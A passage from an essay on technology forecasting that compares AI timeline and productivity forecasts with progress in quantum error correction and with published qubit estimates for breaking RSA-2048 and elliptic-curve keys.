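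Armstrong and Sotala's distrust of expert dates still looks sound, but the popular conclusion that AI is always further off than its enthusiasts think has held up badly. A forecaster who in 2012 expected human-level AI in 15 to 25 years was predicting 2027–37, which no longer looks foolish. Several cautious forecasts from the same period look worse. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) recalls that Robin Hanson in 2012 asked AI experts how far their fields had come in twenty years, and concluded from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away. (If a field has covered 10 per cent of the distance in 20 years, the rest will take another 180 at the same speed.) In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng drew up a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It omits programming, mathematics and answering questions, which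 are now among the things AI does best.

Forecasters have sometimes predicted a technology's abilities well but its effects poorly. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted year by year how AI would develop up to 2026. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who disagree with him about most things, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. He mostly got the direction of social change wrong, as he has acknowledged.

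### Extrapolating the past or adding up resources

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mostly disputes about history. It distinguishes "transformationalists", who expect profound change, from "skeptics", who do not, and finds that both rely on assumptions about how technology has developed. The American historian Henry Adams made an early optimistic forecast based on such assumptions. In 1904, he used the growth of coal production to derive a law of accelerating progress, and predicted that by 2025 at the latest the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

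The best example of the dispute is the disagreement between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thinks technological progress as a whole grows exponentially, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks it follows an S-curve and will level off. Early data can't settle this because the two curves start out nearly identical. When growth on an S-curve has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 1 per cent higher. At 10 per cent of the ceiling the gap is 11 per cent, which rough data can still hide, and the exponential is not twice as high until the halfway point. Modis's curves have failed too. In 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has passed 92 per cent.

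Fisher and Severini are right that nobody can predict the 2040s from a graph. They also cite evidence against steady acceleration, including an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. But they go too far when they treat AI forecasts as matters of outlook more than of technical fact. People can check whether a model can write a working program or prove a theorem, and much of the recent argument has been about such questions.

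Erdil prefers to forecast from the resources a task requires rather than from the pace of past progress. He takes the human brain as proof that about 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough for human abilities. A person has lived for about a billion (10⁹) seconds by the age of 30, so learning those abilities takes at most about 10²⁴ operations. Developers began using more than that to train their largest models in around 2023. On this view, they still lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil estimates that evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find one.

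He gets a probability by assuming that the computing needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between what people have already used and 10⁴⁵. If they have used 10³⁰, there are 15 powers of ten left. He expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of them, so the chance of success is 3/15, or 20 per cent. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10 per cent because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

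The method uses no source case, but it still requires judgement. If people have used only 10²⁶ operations so far, the estimate falls only from 20 per cent to 16. The result depends far more on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely. If every *number* of operations up to 10⁴⁵ were equally likely instead, the chance by 2030 would be about one in a trillion. Erdil's choice is more sensible, and it resembles Davidson's practice of treating each proportional increase in effort as one trial. But the estimate depends on this choice much as estimates from other methods depend on a reference class.

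Erdil's criticism of extrapolation is stronger than his own estimate. His example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 prediction that AI would add about 0.7 per cent to American output over ten years. Acemoglu estimated that language models could affect 20 per cent of tasks. Automation would be worth the cost for 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks, and would cut their total costs by about 15 per cent, which gives the 0.7 per cent gain. Each step is reasonable for the AI of the time, but the 20 per cent covers tasks that models could already do or nearly do, and the number of such tasks has grown every year.

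### Electricity as a guide to the spread of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities may advance quickly but argue that its effects will still come slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and relies on the same history of factories that David used. In a slide presentation of the same name, based on the essay, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

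In *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario on the other side, a laboratory automates its own research and produces superhuman AI in relative isolation. *Lab vs. Life*, a comparison of the two, sets out the four steps that Narayanan and Kapoor expect instead: researchers invent a method, developers turn it into a product, people and firms start to use the product, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit it. Progress in the laboratory speeds up only the beginning of this sequence, and what people learn from using the products feeds back into research.

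Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that the argument neglects recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the obstacles they mean are outside the machine, so improving its design would not remove them. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. They also said that people should not become more sympathetic to their view after a disappointing model or less sympathetic after a breakthrough. This position is consistent, but it means that news about AI's abilities, which is most AI news, can hardly count for or against their view.

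*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes the choice of reference class. It accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies. This reasoning is sound, since a fast technology and a slow one can look alike in their first few years. Baily, Byrne and colleagues identify one way AI might differ. They class generative AI both as a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and as an invention that makes research itself more efficient, like the microscope. They still expect the effect on productivity to depend on how fast firms adopt it, and adoption has usually been slow.

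Steam is another precedent besides electricity. The IMF (2025) compared computers with steam and found that the productivity gains from computers were unprecedented in speed and size, which it took as a sign that societies have become better at using new technologies. If so, AI should spread faster than computers did, though a trend through two or three technologies is weak evidence. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, also looks for historical examples, while admitting that it is somewhat odd to use history as a guide to something that has never existed before.

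The electricity analogy for AI has no agreed starting date. Counting David's lag of 38 to 48 years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 puts the surge in productivity in the 2060s. Counting from 1956, when AI research began, puts it between 1994 and 2004. Productivity did surge in that period, but AI had little to do with it.

### What coding agents have changed so far

The best evidence on the spread of AI comes from programming, where AI is most capable and faces few regulations. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, collect the figures available by June 2026. Programmers have adopted AI exceptionally quickly, whereas factories took four decades to adopt electric motors. In a study of 100,000 developers, those with AI agents wrote eight times as many lines of code but released only 30 per cent more software.

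Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap by dividing a programmer's job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and checking and taking responsibility for the result. AI has sped up the writing and left most of the rest to people. Simple arithmetic supports this explanation. Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9 and 61 per cent of their time on coding. If AI made coding instantaneous and other tasks took as long as before, output would rise by 10 per cent at the low end and about 156 per cent at the high end. A rise of 30 per cent would correspond to coding having taken up 23 per cent of the working day.

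AI has had a measurable but modest effect on jobs. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of software engineers was still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Headlines about mass layoffs are a less reliable guide to the effect. New York State asks employers who announce large layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause, and by late May 2026 one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Employers may have reasons not to tick the box, but they also have reasons to blame AI in public. In one survey, 59 per cent of American hiring managers admitted stressing AI when explaining cuts or hiring freezes because investors and others respond better to it than to financial trouble. In another survey, of more than a thousand executives, 21 per cent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and 2 per cent because of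 AI they were already using.

These results fit David's mechanism well. People adopted the new tool quickly, kept the old organisation of work around it, and got a fraction of the possible gain. The results give little indication of how long the reorganisation will take. Narayanan and Kapoor think deciding and checking will resist automation however capable the models become, partly because societies can choose to keep people accountable. Their forecast rests on measurements of agents that better ones have since replaced. If firms come to trust AI with the checking, the 30 per cent could rise quickly without anyone inventing a new way to organise a company.

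Triplett's point about price applies even more strongly to AI than to computers. The cost of doing a given task with AI has been falling much faster than the price of electricity ever did, so a firm has little reason to wait for old equipment to wear out. His prediction about new uses also seems to be coming true. Narayanan and Kapoor report that people now have AI write small single-purpose programs that were never worth a programmer's time. Such uses can multiply without adding much to national output, since nobody would have paid much for them.

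*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a disagreement between the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon. Brynjolfsson expects American productivity to grow by at least 1.8 per cent a year through the 2020s, largely because of AI, and Gordon doubts it. Growth averaged 1.1 per cent in the 2010s, so the forecast requires the rate to rise by more than 60 per cent. The decade's figures will show who was right about the growth rate, but it may take longer to work out whether AI was the reason, as it did with computers after 1995.

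## Quantum computing since 2010 as a test of the comparison

In 2010, Aaronson brought up Babbage to defend a type of quantum computer that nobody could build. Nobody has built one yet, but physicists can now measure much better how far off it is. Their measurements suggest a far shorter wait than Babbage's, and Aaronson has relied on them, rather than on the history of computing, when discussing when one might be built.

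### Qubits, errors and codes

A qubit is a physical object with two states that can stand for 0 and 1, such as a single atom or a tiny superconducting circuit. Until someone measures it, it can be in a combination of both states. Physicists describe the combination with numbers called amplitudes, which, unlike probabilities, can be negative. A quantum program is a series of operations, called gates, arranged so that the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out and those of right answers add up. Aaronson points out in *Quantum Computing* (2024) that people know how to arrange this for only a few practical problems, mainly simulating molecules and materials and breaking codes.

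Shor's algorithm factors large numbers and also solves a related problem called the discrete logarithm. An ordinary computer would need billions of years for either, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026), nearly every website, inbox and bank account depends on that difficulty. The RSA system relies on factoring, usually with 2,048-bit keys (RSA-2048). Elliptic-curve systems, which protect Bitcoin among other things, rely on discrete logarithms and use keys of only 256 bits (ECC-256). Researchers use these two codes to judge designs for large quantum computers because the size of the calculation needed to break each one can be worked out in advance.

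The calculation needs billions of gates, and today's gates fail about once in a thousand uses. An ordinary computer can guard against errors by keeping copies of each bit and using the majority value, but nobody can copy a qubit whose contents are unknown, and measuring it destroys its combination of 0 and 1. So engineers spread the information across a group of physical qubits that acts as one *logical qubit*. According to Naru News' *What is a logical qubit?*, they use extra qubits to check only whether neighbours still have the right relation to each other.

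A bigger group can survive more errors, but it also has more parts that can fail. In a standard approximation for the surface code, the best-studied arrangement, a group of size *d* uses about 2*d*² physical qubits. The chance that it fails in one round of checks is roughly

0.1 × (*p* / 0.01)^((*d* + 1)/2),

where *p* is the error rate of the parts and 0.01 is the threshold. If *p* is above 1 per cent, bigger groups do worse. At 0.5 per cent, going from *d* = 7 (about 100 qubits) to *d* = 25 (about 1,250) cuts the failure rate from 1 in 160 to 1 in 80,000. At 0.1 per cent, the same change cuts it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 trillion. Making the parts five times better makes the large group about a billion times more reliable.

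### The accuracy of two-qubit gates

Gates that act on two qubits are the hardest to get right. In *And yet quantum computing continues to progress* (2024), Aaronson advised anyone following the field to concentrate on the accuracy of these gates. The table combines his figures with those in a talk by the physicist John Preskill (2025).

| Date | Accuracy of two-qubit gates | Average gates per error |
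|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | about 50% | 2 |
| 2019 (Google, 53 qubits) | 99.5% | 200 |
| Early 2024, typical of leading machines | 99.8% | 500 |
| Early 2024, best reported | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| December 2025 (Quantinuum's Helios, 98 qubits) | 99.92% | 1,250 |

Aaronson wrote in 2024 that experimenters had gone three quarters of the way to 99.99 per cent, measured on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic supports him. The error rate had to fall 5,000-fold, or 3.7 steps of ten, and it had fallen 500-fold, or 2.7 steps. Those steps took about 26 years, so at the same pace the last one would take about ten more and end in the mid-2030s. But Gidney (2026), in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*, puts the error rate at around 10 per cent in 1996 and 0.1 per cent now. On his figures the last step would take 15 years and end in about 2041. (Craig Gidney works on quantum computing at Google.)

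The target for gate accuracy is also less definite than it looks. In September 2024 Aaronson said that error correction becomes a net gain at about 99.99 per cent. By then Google had made a logical qubit from about 100 physical qubits that lasted roughly twice as long as they did, when the best gates anywhere were at 99.9 per cent. So 99.99 per cent is better understood as the accuracy at which error correction needs fairly little overhead. In December 2025 Aaronson described gates above 99.9 per cent as at or above the threshold. Recent designs for code-breaking machines are based on an accuracy of about 99.9 per cent, which the best gates already have, though only in machines with about a hundred qubits.

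### How many qubits it takes to break a code

In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced this to under a million qubits running for about a week. Two more estimates appeared in the same week of March 2026, one from Google (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*) and one from the California Institute of Technology and the company Oratomic (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*). In October the French company Alice & Bob announced a record low for the number of qubits multiplied by the running time (press release reproduced in Ur Rehman, 2026, *Alice & Bob Estimates 22,593 Qubits to Break RSA-2048*).

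The last column of the table gives this product, with the time in days.

| Estimate | Code | Physical qubits | Running time | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | about a week | up to 7 million |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 million |
| Alice & Bob, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 71,000 |
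| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | ECC-256 | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | up to 8,000 |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | ECC-256 | 26,000 | 10 days | 260,000 |
| Alice & Bob, October 2026 | ECC-256 | 29,588 | 62 minutes | 1,300 |

Babbush and colleagues make the most cautious assumptions. They consider superconducting qubits in a flat grid, each connected to four neighbours, with one error per thousand gates. Google's chips already work like this on a small scale. Most of the running time is spent on 70 million to 90 million Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit only if two others are both 1. If the control electronics take 10 microseconds to react and overheads add another 50%, 70 million of these gates take about 18 minutes. An attacker could do half the work before knowing which key to break, leaving about nine minutes. For fear of helping attackers, the team published a zero-knowledge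 proof instead of the design. The proof lets others check that a design of the stated size exists without seeing it.

Cain and colleagues assume a machine whose qubits are atoms held in place by laser beams. Because the beams can move any atom next to any other, the design can use codes that need only three or four physical qubits for each logical qubit in memory, where the surface code often needs hundreds. But atoms are slow, and the estimate assumes a round of checks every millisecond, while rounds in recent experiments took several milliseconds. The ten-day figure also depends on performing up to 130 Toffoli gates at once, using a method that researchers have so far simulated for only about ten. Without that assumption, a machine of about 12,000 atoms would take 264 days. For RSA-2048, machines of 11,000 to 14,000 atoms would be enough, but they would need roughly a hundred times as long.

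The Alice & Bob estimate depends on *cat qubits*, superconducting qubits built so that they hardly ever flip between 0 and 1 by accident. The code then has to correct only the other basic error, the phase flip, which changes the relative sign of the qubit's two amplitudes. This saves a great many qubits if the hardware works as well with tens of thousands of them as the company assumes. Cat qubits and atoms are so different that comparing 22,593 of one with 26,000 of the other gives little indication of which machine would be easier to build.

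In the table, the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 falls by a factor of about 200 between 2019 and March 2026, but the number of qubit-days rises slightly. Each new design used fewer qubits for longer. The atomic design is far more efficient per operation, but each round of checks takes about a thousand times as long as with superconducting qubits. Only the Alice & Bob estimate greatly reduces the number of qubit-days. Using fewer qubits for longer was still worthwhile, because nobody can build a machine with a million qubits, whereas waiting 97 days is merely inconvenient, provided the machine keeps running.

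In 2019 Google's best machine had 53 qubits, and breaking RSA-2048 would have taken about 380,000 times as many. By March 2026 experimenters had run error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms, and the 97-day atomic design needed about 200 times as many. Larger machines had reduced the shortfall roughly ninefold and better designs two-hundredfold, for a total of about 1,900-fold. Theorists have therefore done more than engineers to close the gap, at least when it is measured in qubits, whereas in 2010 Aaronson described the wait as one for technology to catch up with theory. The theorists' lead may not last much longer, since Cain and colleagues think that without better gates their qubit counts could fall only by perhaps another factor of two.

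### What has been built by December 2026

Quantinuum's Helios computes with 98 electrically charged atoms. In September 2026 *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reported about one error in every 3,600 operations on its logical qubits. In October *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026), also from Quantinuum, described a single logical qubit made from 73 physical qubits. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, gives its failure rate as 0.0005 per cent, or 1 in 200,000, per round of checks. That experiment only stored information, which is easier than computing with it. On 2 December Ur Rehman (2026), in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*, reported that Helios had also run a universal fault-tolerant computation, using every kind of gate a general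 program needs, while graphics processors worked out the errors.

A team from IBM and the University of Chicago has used the most logical qubits in a hard calculation. According to the technology reporter Hugo Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, the team ran 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates on 70 logical qubits. (A T gate is a kind of gate that is required for universal computing and takes many extra resources to run with error-correcting codes.) No ordinary computer could practically reproduce the result. Rojas calls the qubits error-corrected, which overstates what the team did. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which the team encoded 64 logical qubits in 76 physical ones, checked for errors and discarded the runs in which it found any. This works for a few thousand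 gates but not for billions. If half of all runs survived 3,000 gates, only (1/2)^1000 of them would survive 3 million.

Other groups are trying to build larger systems. Cain and colleagues cite an array of 6,100 trapped atoms that did no computing. Davison (2026), in *IBM comes closer to fault-tolerant quantum computing*, reports that IBM has joined two refrigerated modules as a step towards linking hundreds of chips. According to Quanta Magazine's *Building a Quantum Computer, One Fragile Qubit at a Time* (2026), nobody yet knows which kind of hardware will win. No machine can run Shor's algorithm on a key that anyone uses. Aaronson (2026), writing on 30 November in *Now It Can Be Told*, still treated a scalable machine as hypothetical: "even supposing you had a scalable quantum computer".

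### What moved Aaronson's forecast

In 2010 Aaronson saw no particular reason to expect quantum computers within 10 to 20 years. Airhart (2017) reports in *When Will We Have Quantum Computers?* that Aaronson thought somebody might achieve a smaller goal, quantum supremacy, in the next few years. This meant that a quantum computer would do something, however useless, faster than an ordinary one. In 2019 Google announced that it had achieved this.

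Aaronson's forecasts for the full machine became more definite in 2024. In April he wrote that it would be a surprise if people who really wanted hundreds of fault-tolerant qubits could not have them within a decade. In September he told a workshop for American and Indian security officials that useful machines would arrive within a decade unless something surprising happened. According to MEXC's *Bitcoin Quantum Threat* (2025), in November 2025 he called it "a live possibility" that one would run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 US presidential election. In April 2026, in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, Aaronson (2026) reported that some of the hardware and error-correction experts he trusts most thought a code-breaking machine ought to be possible by around 2029. He added that they might be overoptimistic and that he was "not a timing guy".

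The September 2024 talk is the best evidence of what changed his mind, because he used both kinds of argument in it. He cited flight, early computers and neural networks to answer people who complained that they had already waited twenty years, but he explained his own optimism by saying that "the core of the argument is 2-qubit gate fidelities". He had been telling much the same story about the history of technology since 2010, so that story can't explain why his forecast changed, whereas the gate measurements had changed a great deal. By 2026 he was also relying on other people's judgement, which is harder for outsiders to check than a graph of error rates.

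His use of the history had also changed. In 2024 he said that programmable computers must have looked more fantastical in 1920 than quantum computers do today, and that people built them a few decades later. The Z3 ran 21 years after 1920, so starting the story then rather than in Babbage's time shortens the wait by about four fifths. He did not offer either version as a forecast.

In December 2025, Aaronson used *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* to answer the many people who had asked why he reversed himself. He denied that he had, and quoted a friend's parody of the question, in which he is asked to explain why he said he was 35 ten years ago and now says he is 45. He wrote that he was as confident in the theory as before and still did not know exactly how many years useful quantum computing would take. But he said that progress in 2025 had made him take the companies'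 plans for 2028 or 2029 more seriously.

The denial is fair about the theory, but the joke explains only part of the change in timing. In September 2024 Aaronson was talking about the next ten years, and nineteen months later he was passing on a date about three years away. Getting older accounts for only nineteen months of that difference. The two statements are not exactly comparable, since he gave the first as his own view and the second as other people's, but he had clearly moved towards earlier dates, with good reason.

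Aaronson has also used newer analogies. On 7 April 2026 he answered people who point out that quantum computers have still only factored 15. He compared them to someone dismissing the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it hadn't produced even a tiny nuclear explosion, the Apollo programme in 1967 because nobody had got a tenth of the way to the Moon, or GPT in 2020 because it couldn't do primary-school arithmetic. Like the Babbage story, these analogies counter a bad reason for doubt. But success followed in about one year, two years and a few years, whereas Babbage's idea took more than a century. Aaronson's forecast seems to have shaped his choice of analogies.

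All three examples also succeeded. In the autumn of 1903 Langley had a successful model and a powerful engine but had not achieved manned flight, and his project failed. To judge whether quantum computing is more like Apollo in 1967 or Langley in 1903, one has to look at the error rates and the designs, as Aaronson advises.

### Early transistors and the case for patience

In a December 2025 review in *Science*, Awschalom and colleagues urge patience, citing the early transistor age and the 25-year wait for extreme ultraviolet lithography. Their advice seems at first to contradict the 2029 date.

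A forecaster could get very different dates from this comparison by choosing different milestones. The first transistor computer ran six years after the first transistor, and the first commercial microprocessor went on sale 24 years after it. If 2025 corresponds to 1947, these waits lead to 2031 and 2049. The 25-year wait in the lithography example depends similarly on the starting point. It would have ended in 2019 if counted from Shor's algorithm in 1994, but would end in 2049 if counted from 2024, when Aaronson said the race to build a scalable machine was finally under way.

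The review and the experts Aaronson trusts could both be right, because their forecasts concern different milestones. One very expensive machine that breaks a code in ten days would correspond to ENIAC or Colossus. Reliable quantum hardware that factories can produce in quantity would be closer to the microprocessor, and the history of lithography is good evidence that such hardware takes a long time to develop. That history is weaker evidence about the first machine, because nobody has to manufacture it at a profit.

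### Reasons to doubt 2029, or any date

The mathematician Gil Kalai doubts that fault-tolerant quantum computers are possible. As Aaronson describes his position, quantum mechanics may be correct, but noise will always prevent such machines from working, because the theory of error correction makes unjustified assumptions about that noise. For example, the theory works best if errors are independent, but large groups of qubits might fail together. Aaronson answers that in the quantum supremacy experiments, accuracy declined with size just as it would if errors were independent. He also asks what kind of noise could stop a quantum computer without stopping an ordinary one.

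Gidney thinks Aaronson's side is probably right but that the evidence is weaker than it looks. In a comment on the December 2025 post, he explained that ordinary errors in present experiments are frequent enough to hide rare, unexpected ones. Google had run a simpler test with a much lower error rate and found unexpected failures about once in a million rounds, which it attributed to events such as cosmic rays. It redesigned the chip and reduced them to about one in ten billion rounds. But its main experiment failed about once in a thousand rounds, so even the one-in-a-million failures would have been very hard to see there. Gidney will declare victory over Kalai when logical operations fail only once in a trillion, and he gives that a better than 90 per cent chance before 2030. Helios, at one error in 3,600 operations, is still far from that threshold.

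People can also accept the physics but doubt the date. The company Alice & Bob itself expects hardware capabilities and requirements to converge in the early 2030s. The IBM and Chicago team's experiment used 468 T gates. Building a Toffoli gate takes about four to seven T gates, so Google's design, with 70 million Toffoli gates, would need roughly 600,000 to a million times as many T gates as that experiment. If the number of T gates in the best experiment doubled every year, reaching that total would take about twenty years. Reaching it by the end of 2029 would require nearly hundredfold growth each year.

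Optimists reply that nobody should expect steady doubling. In the surface-code formula, when the physical error rate is a tenth of the threshold, using twelve times as many physical qubits makes a logical qubit a billion times more reliable. Babbush and colleagues argue that quantum computing therefore advances in jumps, as engineers solve one obstacle after another. They compare it to the early car industry, when steam, electric and petrol cars competed and no single measure of progress suited them all. I find this a convincing criticism of simple trend lines, but it weakens confidence in every date, including 2029. The remaining jump is to build tens of thousands of qubits without losing the accuracy engineers have achieved with a hundred.

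### Why nobody has factored 21

The most popular argument for doubting progress in quantum computing, that quantum computers had factored 15 by 2010 and have not factored a larger number since, is also one of the weakest. Gidney (2025), in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, explains that 15 is unusually easy to factor. Most of the work in Shor's algorithm is multiplying by a series of numbers, each the remainder when the square of the previous one is divided by the number to be factored. For 15, starting with 2, the series is 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Multiplying by 1 takes no work, and the first multiplication takes almost none. For 21, the series is 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and so on, so almost every multiplication takes real work.

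Gidney counts 21 two-qubit gates for factoring 15 and 2,405 for factoring 21. With gates that are 99.9 per cent accurate, a run of 2,405 would finish without an error about one time in eleven. Longer runs require error correction, which needs many more qubits. Experimenters have little reason to use those qubits to factor 21 when they can learn more by improving error correction.

Small successes can mislead people too. In April 2026 the organisers of the QDay Prize awarded one bitcoin for breaking a 15-bit elliptic-curve key on a quantum computer. A programmer then replaced the quantum computer's output with random numbers and got equally good results. Gidney explains that for small problems Shor's algorithm succeeds by luck however badly the machine works, so the winning program would have done as well in 1996. Babbush and colleagues add that small records may give little warning of larger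 ones, because once engineers have solved the problems of scale, the time between breaking a 32-bit key and a 256-bit one could be short.

### Babbage's engine and quantum computing side by side

The table applies a checklist like Martino's to the dimensions that mattered most in Babbage's case.

| Dimension | Babbage's Analytical Engine | Quantum computing in 2026 | Effect on the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
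| Theory | No general theory of computing until 1936 | Shor's algorithm since 1994, error correction since 1996 | Shorter |
| Known obstacle | Cost of accurate parts, and an unfinished design | Keeping errors low while adding thousands of qubits | Unclear |
| Funding | No grant; Babbage's own money | Large companies, start-ups and governments | Shorter |
| Researchers | One designer and a few assistants | Many laboratories and at least 18 companies | Shorter |
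| Demand | Almost none | Code-breaking and chemistry, with few other proven uses | Probably shorter |
| Rival technologies | Clerks, later desk calculators | Supercomputers and AI | Longer |
| Measurable progress | None that showed how far there was to go | Gate accuracy, logical error rates, qubit estimates | Shorter |

Quantum computing has had much more theory to guide it than Babbage's engine did. According to Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025), theorists had firmly established by late 1996 that error correction could work, so engineers have since had a definite target. Babbage, by contrast, never settled on a list of instructions for his machine.

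Quantum computing is also clearly getting more effort than Babbage's engine did. The engine was delayed partly because nobody was trying to build one. Babbush and colleagues name 18 companies pursuing five kinds of quantum hardware, so if one approach fails, others may still work. *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) discusses a $215 million contest run by the US Department of Energy.

Demand is harder to judge. A code-breaking machine loses much of its value once people change their codes, and American and British guidance calls for organisations to do so by 2035. The new codes may also be vulnerable. In November 2026 Anthropic's AI found a quantum algorithm against some of the main ones, though Aaronson says it is too slow to be practical even on a large quantum computer. Chemistry may be the more valuable use, but Aaronson has also warned that AI could make quantum simulation increasingly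 unnecessary, as it may already have done for predicting protein shapes. Babbage's machine had no rival improving as fast as AI.

Five of the seven rows suggest a shorter wait, but the known obstacle could outweigh all the others, since money and researchers can't remove a limit set by nature. The table does show that most of the causes of Babbage's delay are missing from quantum computing. Since the duration claim depends on shared causes, it fails even if quantum computers take another seventy years.

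### Results that would count for or against the duration claim

The duration claim implies a date in the mid-2090s, so a machine that broke an RSA-2048 or ECC-256 key in the next twenty years would refute it. The claim's defenders could still rescue it by choosing new dates. If the machine arrived in 2029, for example, it would come 47 years after the discussions of 1982 and 35 years after Shor's algorithm. By coincidence, the triode preceded the first transistor computer by 47 years and the Z3 by 35.

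Some useful tests come well before code-breaking. Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?* describes a machine with 100 good logical qubits that can run about 100,000 gates. It would need a thousand or more physical qubits and would still be at least ten times too small to break codes. If someone builds it in the next few years without throwing away the bad runs, a wait of decades will look much less likely. Reaching Gidney's failure rate of one in a trillion would be even stronger evidence against such a wait.

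A missed deadline in 2029 would be evidence against the experts who suggested that date, but hardly evidence that the wait will last a century. An error rate that stopped falling as engineers added qubits, for a reason that redesign could not fix, would be better evidence of a long wait. Quantum computing would then need a component that nobody had invented, as Aaronson said classical computing once did. If the limit turned out to be a law of nature, as Kalai expects, the wait would never end, and both the possibility claim and the duration claim would be wrong about quantum computers.

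The public may not see all of this evidence. Google has already withheld the details of its best design, and Babbush and colleagues expect companies and governments to become more secretive as they get closer to a code-breaking machine. They think the first sign of one could be stolen cryptocurrency.
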